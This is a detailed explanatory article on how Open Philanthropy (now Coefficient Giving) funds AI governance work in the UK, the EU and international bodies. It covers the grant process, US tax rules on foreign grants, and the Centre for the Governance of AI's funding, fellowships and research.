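# Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants in the UK, the EU and international institutions

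## The funder and its AI governance programme

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is a philanthropic funder and adviser in San Francisco. Its staff look for projects that could do a great deal of good, mostly at charities, universities and research institutes, and recommend them to wealthy donors for funding. The projects cover subjects from malaria and factory farming to housing policy and, since 2015, artificial intelligence (AI). No other philanthropic organisation has put as much money into preventing an AI catastrophe. Part of that money goes to AI governance, meaning the rules and institutions around the technology, and much of the governance work concerns the US government. The funder has also supported researchers in Oxford, think tanks and fellowships in London, groups in Brussels that work on the EU's AI law, studies of possible international institutions,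 and unofficial talks between Western and Chinese experts.

### Good Ventures, recommended grants and the new name

Open Philanthropy's money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who give through their foundation, Good Ventures. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and later Asana, a software company, and he and Tuna have committed to giving away the vast majority of their wealth within their lifetimes. Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between Good Ventures and GiveWell, an organisation that recommends charities based on evidence of how much they achieve per dollar. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). When it announced its new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) said it had directed more than $4 billion since 2014.

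Open Philanthropy mostly directed money that belonged to someone else. Its staff investigated an organisation and, if convinced, recommended a grant, which Good Ventures or occasionally another donor then paid. A "recommended grant" is one that went through both steps. News stories and grantees' accounts may list the same payment under the name of Open Philanthropy or the donor. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures were very close in practice. The communications director wrote in Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) that for most of its history the organisation had worked primarily as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures". Tuna, one of the two donors, also chaired Open Philanthropy, as Jeremy Klemin (2025) noted in its newsletter, *Open Philanthropy Update*.

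A grantee may spend general support on any of its work, while a project grant pays for one specified piece of work. According to Klemin's newsletter, BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses about transformative AI for professionals, received general support, and Arcadia Impact received a project grant to run a research fellowship on technical AI governance. The difference matters to policy groups because a think tank with general support can put aside a planned report to answer a government consultation that nobody foresaw when the grant began.

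Donors other than Good Ventures gave over $100 million on Open Philanthropy's advice in 2024, and the sum more than doubled in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's (2025) essay on the name change. Many outsiders still thought Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures were the same organisation, and the leadership wanted a name that would make it clear that other donors were welcome. The word "Open" had also come to suggest more transparency than the organisation practised. In its early years it published notes from nearly every conversation its staff had with an expert, but it could not keep this up as it grew.

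When Open Philanthropy changed its name, each programme became a fund that outside donors can join. Each fund now shows its own set of featured grants instead of using a single shared database, which makes it harder for outsiders to add up the grants. Allowing new donors to join has probably made little difference so far to who pays for the AI policy grants. The Chronicle of Philanthropy, in *Major-Gift Fundraising*, reported at the time of the renaming that outside donors had given more than $300 million over two years, mostly to global health.

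### The AI programme and the people who run it

Open Philanthropy began working on AI two years before the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and seven years before the release of ChatGPT. It focused on what it calls transformative AI, which Luke Muehlhauser's 2020 essay *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* defines as software with at least as profound an effect on the world's course as the Industrial Revolution had. Because the definition depends on the software's effects, it does not require a machine that matches humans at everything. In Muehlhauser's example, a handful of narrow systems would qualify if the United States and Russia used them to automate key parts of nuclear command and they became the main cause of an unintended large-scale nuclear war.

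In 2016 the organisation put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, and its president, Emily Oehlsen, recalled the estimate in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* and described the catastrophes they have in mind. People might misuse AI to design biological weapons or entrench an authoritarian government. Companies and governments might hand over so many decisions to AI agents that they lose control. Military and information systems might change so fast that states stumble into conflict during a crisis.

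In the early years there were few researchers to fund and no agreed plan of action. Open Philanthropy paid for academic research, helped to set up institutions and supported the training of specialists. It gave grantees wide latitude, and many of them disagreed with one another about what the risks were. Berger and Oehlsen count this disagreement as a strength of the approach.

The programme changed its own name a month before the organisation did, from Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence to Navigating Transformative AI. Some people had taken the old name as a sign of hostility to AI in general, as Coefficient Giving's *AI Program Update* (2025) explained; the vast majority of the work would still aim at reducing catastrophic risk. It comes in three kinds:

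- technical safety research, which tries to make AI systems themselves more trustworthy and easier to control;
- governance and policy, which develops the frameworks within which companies and governments build and use them;
- capacity building, which brings people into the field and trains them, through courses, fellowships and careers advice.

These areas overlap. Klemin's newsletter listed both the BlueDot grant and the Arcadia fellowship under capacity building, although the fellowship is about governance. Counting only the governance team's grants would miss funding like this.

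Oehlsen oversees all the work on global catastrophic risks, which includes the AI and biosecurity funds. The division's deputy director is George Rosenfeld, who described his worries about AI to friends and family in *A Personal Letter from George Rosenfeld on Transformative AI* (2026). Muehlhauser long ran all the AI governance and policy work, both in the US and abroad. In July 2026 the funder split that job in two, as it announced in *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (Coefficient Giving, 2026). Watney, who had co-founded the Institute for Progress, an American think tank that Open Philanthropy supported from early on, took over US AI policy along with the funder's work on economic growth and its relations with government. Muehlhauser kept the rest and renamed his team AI Governance & International Policy. His staff may still make some American policy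 grants, though the hope is that Watney will eventually handle all of them.

The sums involved are only partly public. Berger wrote in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that the organisation had directed over $1 billion in 2025, more than in any earlier year and over 50% more than in 2024. Technical AI safety accounted for $157 million of that, in more than 200 grants, up from $46 million the year before. The letter gives no matching figure for governance and policy, and outsiders cannot calculate one exactly because some grants never appear on the website. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a roundup of who pays for work in the field, had no figure for the unpublished grants. Any total for governance, or for governance grants outside the United States, is therefore a minimum. Nearly every fund has a larger budget in 2026, but Berger warned that AI giving might not rise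 dramatically this year. Some teams will spend time helping to start organisations that could absorb much larger sums in 2027 and 2028.

### Why a funder worried about catastrophe pays for policy

Muehlhauser defined AI governance broadly, as the local and global norms, laws, policies and institutions that shape how the development and use of AI affect society. His definition includes rules that companies make for themselves but excludes technical work on the systems. He divided the grants between research on which arrangements would help and practical work to get good ideas adopted. His main example of research was the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which began at the University of Oxford. He also named two Washington institutions that trained and advised governments, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University and the Wilson Center, which ran seminars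 on AI for members of Congress and their staff.

The economic argument for spending charitable money on AI governance rests on incentives. A company that builds a more capable system collects the reward at once, while the risks are uncertain and distant and fall largely on other people. Competition pushes each company to spend less on safety than would be good for everyone, and governments, in Coefficient Giving's view, have been slow to respond. Technical methods for making AI safer help only if developers use them, and policy work tries to make that more likely.

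Muehlhauser cited a case from 1991 as evidence that a foundation can make a difference here. As the Soviet Union began to break up, with more than 27,000 nuclear weapons on its territory, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force on proliferation. Ash Carter and the others who wrote its main report briefed the US senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Later that year the senators introduced a bill, drafted with Carter's help, that provided hundreds of millions of dollars and scientific expertise to help former Soviet states decommission their nuclear stockpiles. By 2013 the Nunn-Lugar programme had dismantled or eliminated more than 7,600 warheads.

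One success chosen in hindsight cannot show how often such grants succeed. Muehlhauser claimed only that governing a dangerous technology can have a very large effect, and added that he was not comparing the risks of AI to those of the Soviet arsenal. The weapons were in the former Soviet Union, but the report, the briefing and the law were all American.

The funder does not expect most of its policy grants to end this way. It practises what it calls hits-based giving, which accepts that many grants will achieve little or nothing for the sake of a few with enormous results. It chooses causes by their importance, how little money they already attract and how much a donor could change. Within a cause like malaria, staff can estimate the benefit per dollar. They cannot do this with any confidence for grants meant to make a catastrophe less likely, so they choose intermediate goals that seem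 likely to help and rank possible grants by judgement. In 2020 Muehlhauser said he was unsure which policies belonged among those goals.

The funder supports only some AI regulation. Berger and Oehlsen want rules in proportion to the danger, and they are typically sceptical of measures that would do little about the worst cases. They often find rules against smaller harms too restrictive. A group that campaigns on biased hiring software, for example, would struggle to make its case under this programme, whatever its merits.

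### The arenas outside American domestic policy

A grant can buy influence only over the powers that local authorities have, and those powers differ from place to place. The British government relies mainly on cooperation. Its AI Security Institute tests companies' newest models with their agreement, and no general statute requires developers to hand models over. The European Union has more power over companies. Its AI Act binds any company that puts a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many different tasks) on the European market, wherever the company is based, and allows the European Commission to fine those that break the rules. The United Nations and other intergovernmental bodies have no direct authority over companies, and a treaty negotiated through them binds a developer only through the law of a state that has joined it. China's government can require a company to register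 a public chatbot before launch and can order it offline, but this power mainly affects Chinese developers.

Berger and Oehlsen's account of the funder's approach gives little space to the UK, the EU or international institutions. The two legislative proposals that they single out under national policy are both American, one in Congress and the other, SB 53, in California. They list Britain's science and technology ministry among the bodies that helped develop "if-then" safety policies, under which a company commits in advance to certain safeguards if its models reach certain capabilities. A single line covers research into possible international institutions and ways for governments to coordinate. Berger and Oehlsen also call it very important that democracies keep their advantage in AI over authoritarian countries. The funder could share that aim and still pay for talks with Chinese experts,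 but the aim limits what it could want from them, because an agreement that lowered the risk of catastrophe by giving up the democracies' lead would sacrifice something it also values.

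## How a grant from an American foundation reaches a policy group abroad

### From first conversation to payment

Most grants begin when a member of Coefficient Giving's staff notices an organisation and arranges a call. This investigator then writes a short note for senior colleagues, according to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*. If they think the idea is worth pursuing, the investigator usually spends one to three months finding out what the group wants to do, what could go wrong and how it would use a larger or smaller sum. The group spends about 20 hours on this process. Large or multi-year commitments take four to six months. Some teams pay a group that has given a lot of time but gets no grant. Open Philanthropy's *Grant investigation policy* set the usual payment at up to $2,500 for the first two to ten hours and up to $250 an hour after that.

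For a time, groups in any country could also apply through Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which listed international governance among its six subjects. Applicants spent about an hour on an expression of interest and, if invited to continue, two to six hours on a full proposal. A first grant was typically between $200,000 and $2 million a year for one or two years, and general support had to meet a higher standard than a project grant. By October 2024 applications had overwhelmed the staff, who raised the standard for funding. The call closed in January 2026, so until another opens, foreign groups unknown to the staff have one less way to seek a grant. The funder said its staff would spend more time looking for gaps in the field themselves.

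After an investigation, senior leaders usually decide within two weeks whether to approve the grant. Their approval is conditional because the payer makes its own legal checks and may refuse, though over 99.5% of conditionally approved grants have gone through. The payer can be Good Ventures, an affiliated organisation, or one of two American charities where Coefficient Giving has donor-advised funds, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and the National Philanthropic Trust. A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity. The donor gives up ownership of the money but advises the charity on where to send it.

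Foreign recipients wait longer than American ones to be paid. In 2024 the median time from approval to payment was 22 days for American nonprofits and 40 for foreign ones. For universities it was 50 days in the United States and 76 abroad. The gap was similar a year earlier, when Open Philanthropy reported medians of 25 days for American nonprofits and 47 for international grants.

After payment, the investigator usually contacts the grantee about every six months. According to Open Philanthropy, these conversations are central to decisions about renewal. Written reports matter much less. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation needs them for some foreign grants, but Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* advises grantees to spend as little time on them as possible, since its staff usually don't see them. As a grant nears its end, the funder opens a new investigation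 into what the group has achieved and whether to fund it again.

The funder lists the vast majority of its grants online, normally within a few months. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, it makes rare exceptions when publicity could endanger a grantee or make its work much less effective, especially in a sensitive political or legal environment. These exceptions are more likely to apply to work involving China than to work in Britain, so the published list may understate grants involving some countries more than others.

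### Two ways to satisfy American tax law

Much of the extra wait comes from US tax law. A foundation that funds an American charity need only confirm the charity's status in the database of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority. The IRS has usually never examined a think tank in London or Brussels, so the foundation has to show in another way that its money will serve charitable purposes. IRS guidance gives it two main options: it can supervise the individual grant, which is called expenditure responsibility, or establish that the recipient would qualify as a public charity if it were American, which is called an equivalency determination. A foundation that does neither owes tax on the grant, and so does any manager who knowingly approved it. Donor-advised funds must follow such rules too, as NGOsource's *Equivalency Determination* (2023) explains, so paying from one does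 not avoid the problem.

Under expenditure responsibility, the foundation first looks into the group's history, managers and past conduct. The group then signs a commitment to keep records, report every year and repay anything it does not spend on the agreed purpose. The foundation also reports the grant to the IRS. Missing any of these duties makes the grant taxable. In a case described in the IRS's *IRC Section 4945(h)*, the Tax Court ruled against a foundation whose grant documents lacked the required commitments.

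For policy groups, the most restrictive part of the agreement is a promise not to use any of the money to influence legislation. A Brussels group could use the grant to publish a study of the AI Act, because US tax law does not treat nonpartisan analysis as lobbying, but it could not use the money to press members of the European Parliament for an amendment. Coefficient Giving can support lobbying through some of the other entities that pay its grants, but those grants require extra compliance work and sometimes formal reports.

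An equivalency determination takes more work at the start and less later. A lawyer, accountant or other qualified tax adviser reviews the group's founding documents, activities and finances, and the foundation can generally rely on their written advice for two consecutive tax periods. Foundations could rely on a sworn statement from the grantee alone until new rules ended this in 2015, as the law firm Farella Braun + Martel explained in *Final Regulations Provide Guidance for Private Foundations Making Foreign Grants*. Small legal details can stop a grant. For example, the Mott Foundation, an American funder, cannot give general support to a foreign group unless its founding documents or local law make clear that its assets would pass to another charity if it closed.

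The Council on Foundations' *Equivalency Determination or Expenditure Responsibility* recommends equivalency determination for general support and long relationships, and expenditure responsibility for one-off grants. Under equivalency determination, a policy group with an ordinary general-support grant also does not have to make the promise about legislation, but it still cannot make lobbying a substantial part of its work.

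Some groups cannot get a determination because they depend too heavily on one donor. Schools and hospitals qualify because of the type of institution they are, but most other charities must show that about a third of their support comes from the public, and large gifts count only in part. CAF America, a charity that helps American donors give abroad, gives the example of a charity with an income of $1 million, half of it from a single foundation. The calculation excludes $825,000 of large gifts, which leaves public support at 17.5%, so the charity fails. The same could happen to an AI governance group funded mainly by Good Ventures. Paying the grant from one of the two donor-advised funds may help, because American charities can count grants from those funds, but not from Good Ventures, as public support.

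Coefficient Giving tells foreign nonprofits that either procedure commonly takes 45 to 90 days. The median wait of 40 days in 2024 suggests that many avoid the full process. One way to avoid it is to have a certificate already on file with NGOsource, a service that makes these determinations, because the funder can then buy a copy. Few prices are published. An undated research outline by Wonder put outside legal advice for one determination at $5,000 to $10,000, which would be a noticeable share of a $35,000 grant but trivial for a grant of $2 million.

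### Sending the money through an American charity

A foundation can avoid both procedures by giving to an American public charity that works with the foreign group. Such a charity may spend the money on the group's behalf, for example by hiring contractors or paying for travel. It may also act as a fiscal sponsor, taking a project under its own legal status, receiving grants for it and answering for how it spends them. Coefficient Giving suggests fiscal sponsorship to new organisations that do not yet have tax-exempt status.

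The intermediary has to have real control over who receives the money. If a foundation picks the final recipient and the American charity merely forwards the money, the IRS may treat the payment as a direct grant to the foreign group. Ezel's *Private Letter Ruling 202531009* (2025) summarises a recent case in which a foundation gave to two foreign charities that would pass money on. The IRS approved the plan on the understanding that those charities would choose the recipients. The foundation still had to exercise expenditure responsibility because its intermediaries were foreign.

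### How GovAI received its early grants

Two early grants to GovAI went through other organisations, for different reasons. In 2020, when GovAI was still part of the University of Oxford, Open Philanthropy recommended $450,000 for its general support through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI). GovAI planned to use the money for visits by two senior researchers and a postdoc. BERI is an American public charity that provides free services to university research groups, according to the EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*.

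Open Philanthropy's page on the grant gives no reason for sending the money through BERI. One possible explanation is tax law, since a grant to BERI needed neither of the procedures for foreign recipients. The other is that universities are slow to spend money. Open Philanthropy gave that reason for another grant to BERI, to help a research centre known as CHAI, saying that it is "often difficult for academic institutions to flexibly spend funds" on support services. CHAI is at the University of California, Berkeley, so the rules on foreign grants cannot explain the use of BERI for that grant.

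Conditions at Oxford also point to the second explanation, flexibility. GovAI belonged to the Future of Humanity Institute, whose faculty at Oxford froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020. *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)* quotes the institute's final report, in which Anders Sandberg, a researcher there, described how staff had to read and write 308 emails before they could use one small grant, even after both the funder and the university had approved it. None of this evidence concerns the $450,000 directly, but it makes flexibility the more likely motive. Open Philanthropy later recommended $35,000 through BERI for research at another Oxford group, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

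By the time of the second grant, $2,537,600 in December 2021, GovAI had left the university. Its director, Allan Dafoe, had taken a senior job at DeepMind, and Oxford would not let him hold both posts. According to *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, GovAI's status as a university centre depended on his appointment, so its leaders decided to set up an independent organisation. They relaunched GovAI on 29 October 2021 with "temporary fiscal sponsorship" from the Centre for Effective Altruism, an Oxford charity whose legal entity was later renamed Effective Ventures. The December grant went through that charity.

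GovAI said it used this arrangement because it needed a legal home while it registered as a charity. In the meantime, Effective Ventures' trustees had authority over it. The route may also have avoided the foreign-grant rules, depending on which part of the sponsor took the money. InfluenceWatch's *Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA)* describes two legally separate bodies, one a charity in England and Wales and the other in the United States. A payment to the English body would still have needed a determination or expenditure responsibility.

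GovAI could not receive grants directly until it had its own legal entity, probably after the first half of 2023. Longterm Wiki's *General Support of Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI)* lists a grant from that period in which another donor's money still went to Effective Ventures. GovAI now describes the organisation it left Oxford to create as an independent 501(c)(3), the American tax category for charities. An American foundation can fund such an organisation without using either foreign-grant procedure.

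### Rules where the money arrives

Coefficient Giving warned in its call for proposals that the recipient country's rules on foreign funds might delay a grant, but it did not name any country or any grant that such rules had delayed. In GovAI's case, the documented obstacles were Oxford's decision about its director and the time it took to register a charity. The British, European and Chinese rules below could affect a grant, but the funder's and GovAI's accounts do not link any of them to a particular delay or refusal.

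English charity law limits political activity whoever the donor is. A charity may campaign for a change in the law if this serves its charitable purpose, but it may not exist for a political purpose or support a party. For example, a charity that educates the public about AI could publish a report recommending licences for developers, but a group founded solely to get a licensing bill through Parliament could not register as a charity. It could operate as an ordinary company, but then it would probably fail an equivalency determination, and under expenditure responsibility American rules would require it to promise not to use the grant to influence legislation. Britain's Foreign Influence Registration Scheme, in force since July 2025, applies to people who try to influence politics at the direction of a foreign state, so a grant from a private foundation acting on its own account does not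 by itself require registration.

The EU allows foreign funding of groups that seek to influence its policy, but its Transparency Register requires some of them to disclose large contributions. Such groups, including think tanks and charities, must be on the register to meet a European commissioner or hold a lobbyist's pass to the Parliament. Those that do not represent commercial interests must name any contributor who gives more than €10,000 and more than 10% of their budget. A Brussels group that relied on Good Ventures would have to disclose this to the officials it hoped to persuade. The funder has said that local donors are a better fit for some policy groups abroad.

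In December 2023 the European Commission proposed a directive to tighten the rules on lobbying on behalf of countries outside the EU. Lobbyists would have to register nationally, keep records and disclose what those countries paid them. The proposal covers foreign governments and private bodies whose actions can be attributed to a government, so it would not normally apply to an independent American foundation. The directive would take effect only after the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a text and each country wrote it into national law.

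China's rules are much stricter. A law in force since 2017 requires a foreign nonprofit working on the mainland either to register an office with the police, sponsored by an approved Chinese body, or to have a Chinese partner file for a temporary activity of up to a year. Chinese organisations may not take money for mainland activities from a foreign nonprofit that has done neither, and no foreign nonprofit may fund political activity there. An American foundation could more easily pay a Western institute to bring Chinese experts to a meeting in Europe. If the institute held the meeting in Beijing, it might need a Chinese partner to file for permission.

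## The Centre for the Governance of AI and academic research in Oxford

### From Yale to Oxford, London and Washington

A research group on the global politics of AI started at Yale University in 2016, and a second group, the Governance of AI Program, started at Oxford a year later. Allan Dafoe, then an associate professor at Oxford, founded GovAI in 2018 to succeed both, according to GovAI. It was part of the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that studied threats to humanity's long-term future. Open Philanthropy also recommended grants to the institute, but that money paid for research on other dangers too, such as pandemics. Muehlhauser's list of AI governance grants up to 2020 includes any grant that AI governance motivated even in part, so it doesn't show separately how much went to early governance research at Oxford.

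GovAI mostly did academic research in these years. Its 2021 publications included a survey of 524 machine learning researchers, a study of the US government's existing powers over AI, and a history of the Baruch Plan, a failed American proposal of 1946 for international control of nuclear technology. That year a reader asked whether an organisation co-led by a DeepMind employee could study the regulation of AI companies fairly. GovAI replied that its policy work had "seldom passed judgment on whether there should be more or less regulation". It added that governments increasingly wanted to regulate AI, and that its research had begun to offer them more concrete advice.

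Ben Garfinkel, a founding member of the Yale group, took over from Dafoe when GovAI left the University of Oxford in 2021, and he still runs it. GovAI stayed in the city until April 2025, when it moved to King's Cross in London. By then it had also left its fiscal sponsor. In its annual report, GovAI (2026) called 2025 its first full year as an independent organisation. The British organisation is a subsidiary of an American parent corporation, according to the privacy policy of GovAI (2026). GovAI had 40 full-time staff at the end of 2025, up from around 30 in January. It spent $11.9 million that year, almost twice as much as in 2024. About 60% went on staff and fellows, and the rest on offices, events, travel and contractors.

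GovAI has also turned towards Washington. In early 2024 it sought a US policy researcher to work there, according to *Research Scholar (US Policy)*, a job advertisement published by On Think Tanks. Its 2024 annual report listed more research tailored to American policymakers among its plans for 2025. It held its first Washington fellowship in October 2025, opened an office in the city and has announced two more fellowships there for 2027. GovAI still advises British and European officials, but the expansion it planned for 2026 focused largely on the United States.

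GovAI's U.S. AI Policy Program, which runs from September to December 2026, teaches congressional and executive-branch staff and think-tank researchers how companies build AI systems and what governments might do about them. The syllabus covers chips and data centres, competition between great powers, and federal and state proposals for regulation. Each week, participants spend about three hours reading and two in an evening session, in person or online. According to GovAI (2026), they must attend nine of the twelve sessions, write a policy memo or an opinion article, and pass an oral exam to list the course on their CVs. A grant to GovAI can therefore pay for work on American policy, which makes it harder to calculate how much money went abroad.

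### The grants and GovAI's dependence on them

Open Philanthropy recommended its first grant to GovAI in 2020. The table below lists the published grants since then. A dash means the published entry doesn't state the grant's length.

| Date | Amount | Length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $450,000 | – | General support |
| December 2021 | $2,537,600 | – | Field-building |
| September 2022 | $50,532 | – | Workshop on compute strategy |
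| Undated | $19,200 | – | Research assistant |
| May 2023 | $3,000,000 | – | General support |
| October 2024 | $2,500,000 | – | General support |
| November 2024 | $400,000 | Two years | General support |
| November 2024 | $600,000 | Three years | General support |
| February 2025 | $2,995,207 (two grants) | – | General support |
| February 2025 | $441,613 | – | Field-building |
| June 2025 | $2,800,000 | – | General support |

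The amounts add up to about $15.8 million. More than 60% of it, $9.7 million, came in the nine months from October 2024 to June 2025. The total is higher, because Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* (2025) mentions earlier support in May 2025 without giving the amount. GovAI may also have received grants since then. It named Coefficient Giving among its funders for 2025, and Coefficient Giving no longer keeps a single public database that would show later grants.

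The two grants of November 2024 have the same title, but the funder describes the larger one as separate from the other in a note reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *GovAI — General Support (November 2024)*. The two entries for May 2023, however, refer to the same grant. Open Philanthropy listed it at $1.5 million after a revision in March 2024, and Good Ventures listed it at $3 million after another in July, so adding the two figures would count the first $1.5 million twice.

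GovAI has said that most of its funding so far came from Open Philanthropy, and the early figures are consistent with this. EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI* (2022) reported that by July 2022 Open Philanthropy had contributed nearly $3 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund more than $600,000, and Effective Altruism Funds more than $170,000. Open Philanthropy gave about four-fifths of the total from these three funders, but a somewhat smaller share of everything GovAI had raised, because the list omits other donors, including one who asked to remain anonymous.

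Open Philanthropy's share of GovAI's spending in recent years can only be estimated, because GovAI's 2025 annual report gives its total spending and names its funders but doesn't list what each one paid. The published grants of 2025 come to $6.2 million, or 52% of what GovAI spent that year. Some of that money may be for later years, and some of the 2025 spending must have come from earlier grants. Combining two years reduces this problem. GovAI spent roughly $18 million in 2024 and 2025, and the $9.7 million in grants equals 54% of that. The share could approach two-thirds if the missing grant of May 2025 and the increase of July 2024 were included.

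GovAI also names the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview Philanthropy and individual donors as funders for 2025. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI)* puts the Survival and Flourishing Fund's contribution in its 2025 round at $756,000, including $696,000 in matching money. GovAI probably depends less on Open Philanthropy than it did in 2022, but it would still have to shrink a great deal if Open Philanthropy's grants stopped.

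Most of this money was general support, so nobody can trace a particular paper or fellowship to a particular grant. A funder that provides about half of GovAI's budget can reasonably claim about half the credit for its work, and should accept the same share of the blame for its failures. The next three cases cover a line of research that reached policymakers, the fellowships, and a paper from December 2025.

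### Research on how companies manage risk

Several large AI developers have published if-then policies, usually called safety frameworks, that set the thresholds at which a model needs stronger safeguards. The company usually writes the framework, tests the model and decides whether it has followed it. GovAI's risk management team studies the weaknesses of this arrangement.

One of its papers in 2025 addressed the lack of outside checks by setting out how an independent reviewer could assess whether a company was following its framework. Another examined clauses that let a company relax its safeguards if a competitor has already released a similarly dangerous model. Such clauses could let each company use the other's lower standard as a reason to lower its own, and the researchers raised concerns about them. In a survey with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD),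 a body of mostly wealthy countries, experts generally agreed that companies should not set the thresholds alone.

This research became useful to lawmakers once the EU began to apply its AI Act. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a Code of Practice explains how they can do so. Markus Anderljung, GovAI's director of policy and research, helped draft the code as a vice-chair. Other GovAI staff gave the European Commission's research service expert opinions on which models the Act covers. The team now plans to study how companies can comply with the Act and with new laws in California and New York.

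Anderljung's role is easy to verify, but his influence on the text is much harder to establish, because he was one of several chairs and vice-chairs, and the developers who would have to follow the code also took part. GovAI does not claim in its annual report that any passage of the code came from its papers. The appointment does show that the organisers of the drafting considered him an expert, and he had built that expertise partly at an institute that Open Philanthropy had supported for years.

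### The fellowships and where the alumni went

GovAI's seasonal fellowship lasts three months. Fellows choose a research project, work on it with a supervisor, attend seminars and meet people in the field. GovAI held two rounds a year, both in Britain, until 2025, when it added the one in Washington. It received 18,000 applications in 2025, up from 9,700 the year before, and accepted fewer than one in 200. The annual report gives the number of fellows as 74 in one place and 81 in another. If the higher number is right, the programme more than doubled in a year. GovAI planned to take about 100 fellows in 2026, including some with a background in communications, fundraising or operations, because it thought the field was short of such people.

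A smaller programme brings in research scholars for a year, and had 15 of them in 2025. GovAI has increasingly lent staff to other bodies, including Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the OECD. Scholars who finished in 2025 went on to the UK AI Security Institute, Microsoft and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Some of the seasonal fellows also joined the AI Security Institute, and others went to Google DeepMind, Anthropic or American think tanks such as the Foundation for American Innovation.

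According to GovAI's own records, about 60% of former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after they finish. Most of the others are studying for a degree, have temporary posts or work in another field. No outside organisation appears to have checked the figure. Even if it is accurate, it does not show how many of these people would have found such jobs anyway. Applicants who get through such a competitive selection are likely to have good prospects wherever they go. GovAI could test this by comparing the careers of former fellows with those of applicants it only just rejected. It has recently built a database of its alumni's careers, which would supply one side of the comparison.

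Jade Leung, whom GovAI listed as an affiliate when it relaunched, became chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute and the British prime minister's adviser on AI. The funder probably hoped for careers like hers when it paid for field-building. One person in a government that is short of expertise may matter more than many reports. However, an outsider cannot tell how much GovAI contributed to her later work.

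### A paper on bioterrorism

AI companies test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon. The results measure how well a model answers questions or guides a laboratory task, but not how much more likely an attack has become. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, which GovAI published in December 2025, Luca Righetti proposed a way to estimate that increase from the test results. He built a simple model from historical cases, expert judgement and the frequency of comparable events.

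Righetti's main scenario concerns attackers who act alone. He supposed that, among people with a science or engineering degree, AI raised the share who could make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and that it also helped them plan an attack. Under those assumptions, the chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic in a given year rises from 0.15% to 1.0%. He estimated that this increase is equivalent to 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, or a loss of about $100 billion. The expected deaths are an average over many years without such an epidemic and a few in which one kills, by the same arithmetic, about 1.4 million people. The damage would be greater if AI also helped to discover new viruses, and safeguards could reduce it considerably.

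Six specialists and five superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) reviewed the paper. Their median estimates were similar to Righetti's, though all were very uncertain. This is better support than GovAI can offer for most of its claims about its own influence. But reviewers who have read an author's figure may stay close to it, and neither they nor Righetti could compare the model with real attacks of this kind. The method may be more useful than the number, because a critic can change one assumption and see how far the estimated risk falls. A company could also use the method to decide which test result should trigger stronger safeguards.

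Righetti also worked on a larger study in which experts and forecasters predicted when language models would reach certain biological capabilities. The models had already passed thresholds that the experts did not expect them to reach until after 2030. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for his research on forecasting, was a co-author.

Much of GovAI's recent research, unlike its work on bioterrorism, is not close to the funder's central concerns. Its staff and their co-authors ran a randomised trial of AI tools in legal work and found productivity gains of 34% to 140% on most tasks. Amelia Michael compared the cost of a data centre in the United Arab Emirates with one in the United States and concluded that the total would be about the same. American companies must therefore have another reason for their interest in building there, such as subsidies or a wish to guard against delays at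 home.

### The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative

In March 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended a much longer grant to GovAI's former university: £4,251,555 (about $5.4 million) over four years for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, according to Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative* (2025). The grant was to create a programme in technical AI governance, which is technical analysis that helps people govern AI. For example, lawyers and political scientists can write a limit on the computing power used to train a model, but they need engineers to tell them whether a government could measure how much a company has used and enforce the limit.

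The money supports postgraduate students, postdoctoral researchers and visiting faculty. GovAI also trains people, but its fellows leave after three months and its research scholars after a year, often for a job in government or industry. A doctoral student can spend several years on one problem and then teach others to work on it. Unlike GovAI, a university can also award degrees. The funder has to accept slower results and more administration, a burden GovAI was glad to reduce when it left Oxford.

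GovAI has mostly received general support, which lets it answer officials' requests as they come. A university department that recruits doctoral students needs to know that it can pay them until they finish, and the terms of the Oxford grant suit that need. The grant averages about £1.06 million a year for one programme, and no renewal falls due in the middle of a student's research. The programme is less than halfway through its four years, so it is early to judge it by the careers or publications of the people it supports.

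The two organisations share some people. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at the Initiative, is on GovAI's board and published a GovAI paper in 2025 on inference scaling, the practice of improving an AI system's answers by using more computing power each time it runs. The Oxford grant therefore widened the range of disciplines that Open Philanthropy supported in Britain more than the range of people.

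### Can one funder narrow a research field?

Researchers in a field that depends on one funder may come to study only what that funder cares about, even if nobody tells them to. They know what the funder considers important, and an institute that needs its grant renewed has a reason to hire people interested in the same questions. In his 2020 essay, Muehlhauser described support for GovAI as a way to identify and help capable people with a passion for making transformative AI turn out well. Someone who thinks catastrophic risk is exaggerated, and would rather study how welfare offices use AI, is less likely to apply to such an institute or to get in. After several years of fellowships, people in the field could mistake the result of this selection for agreement among experts.

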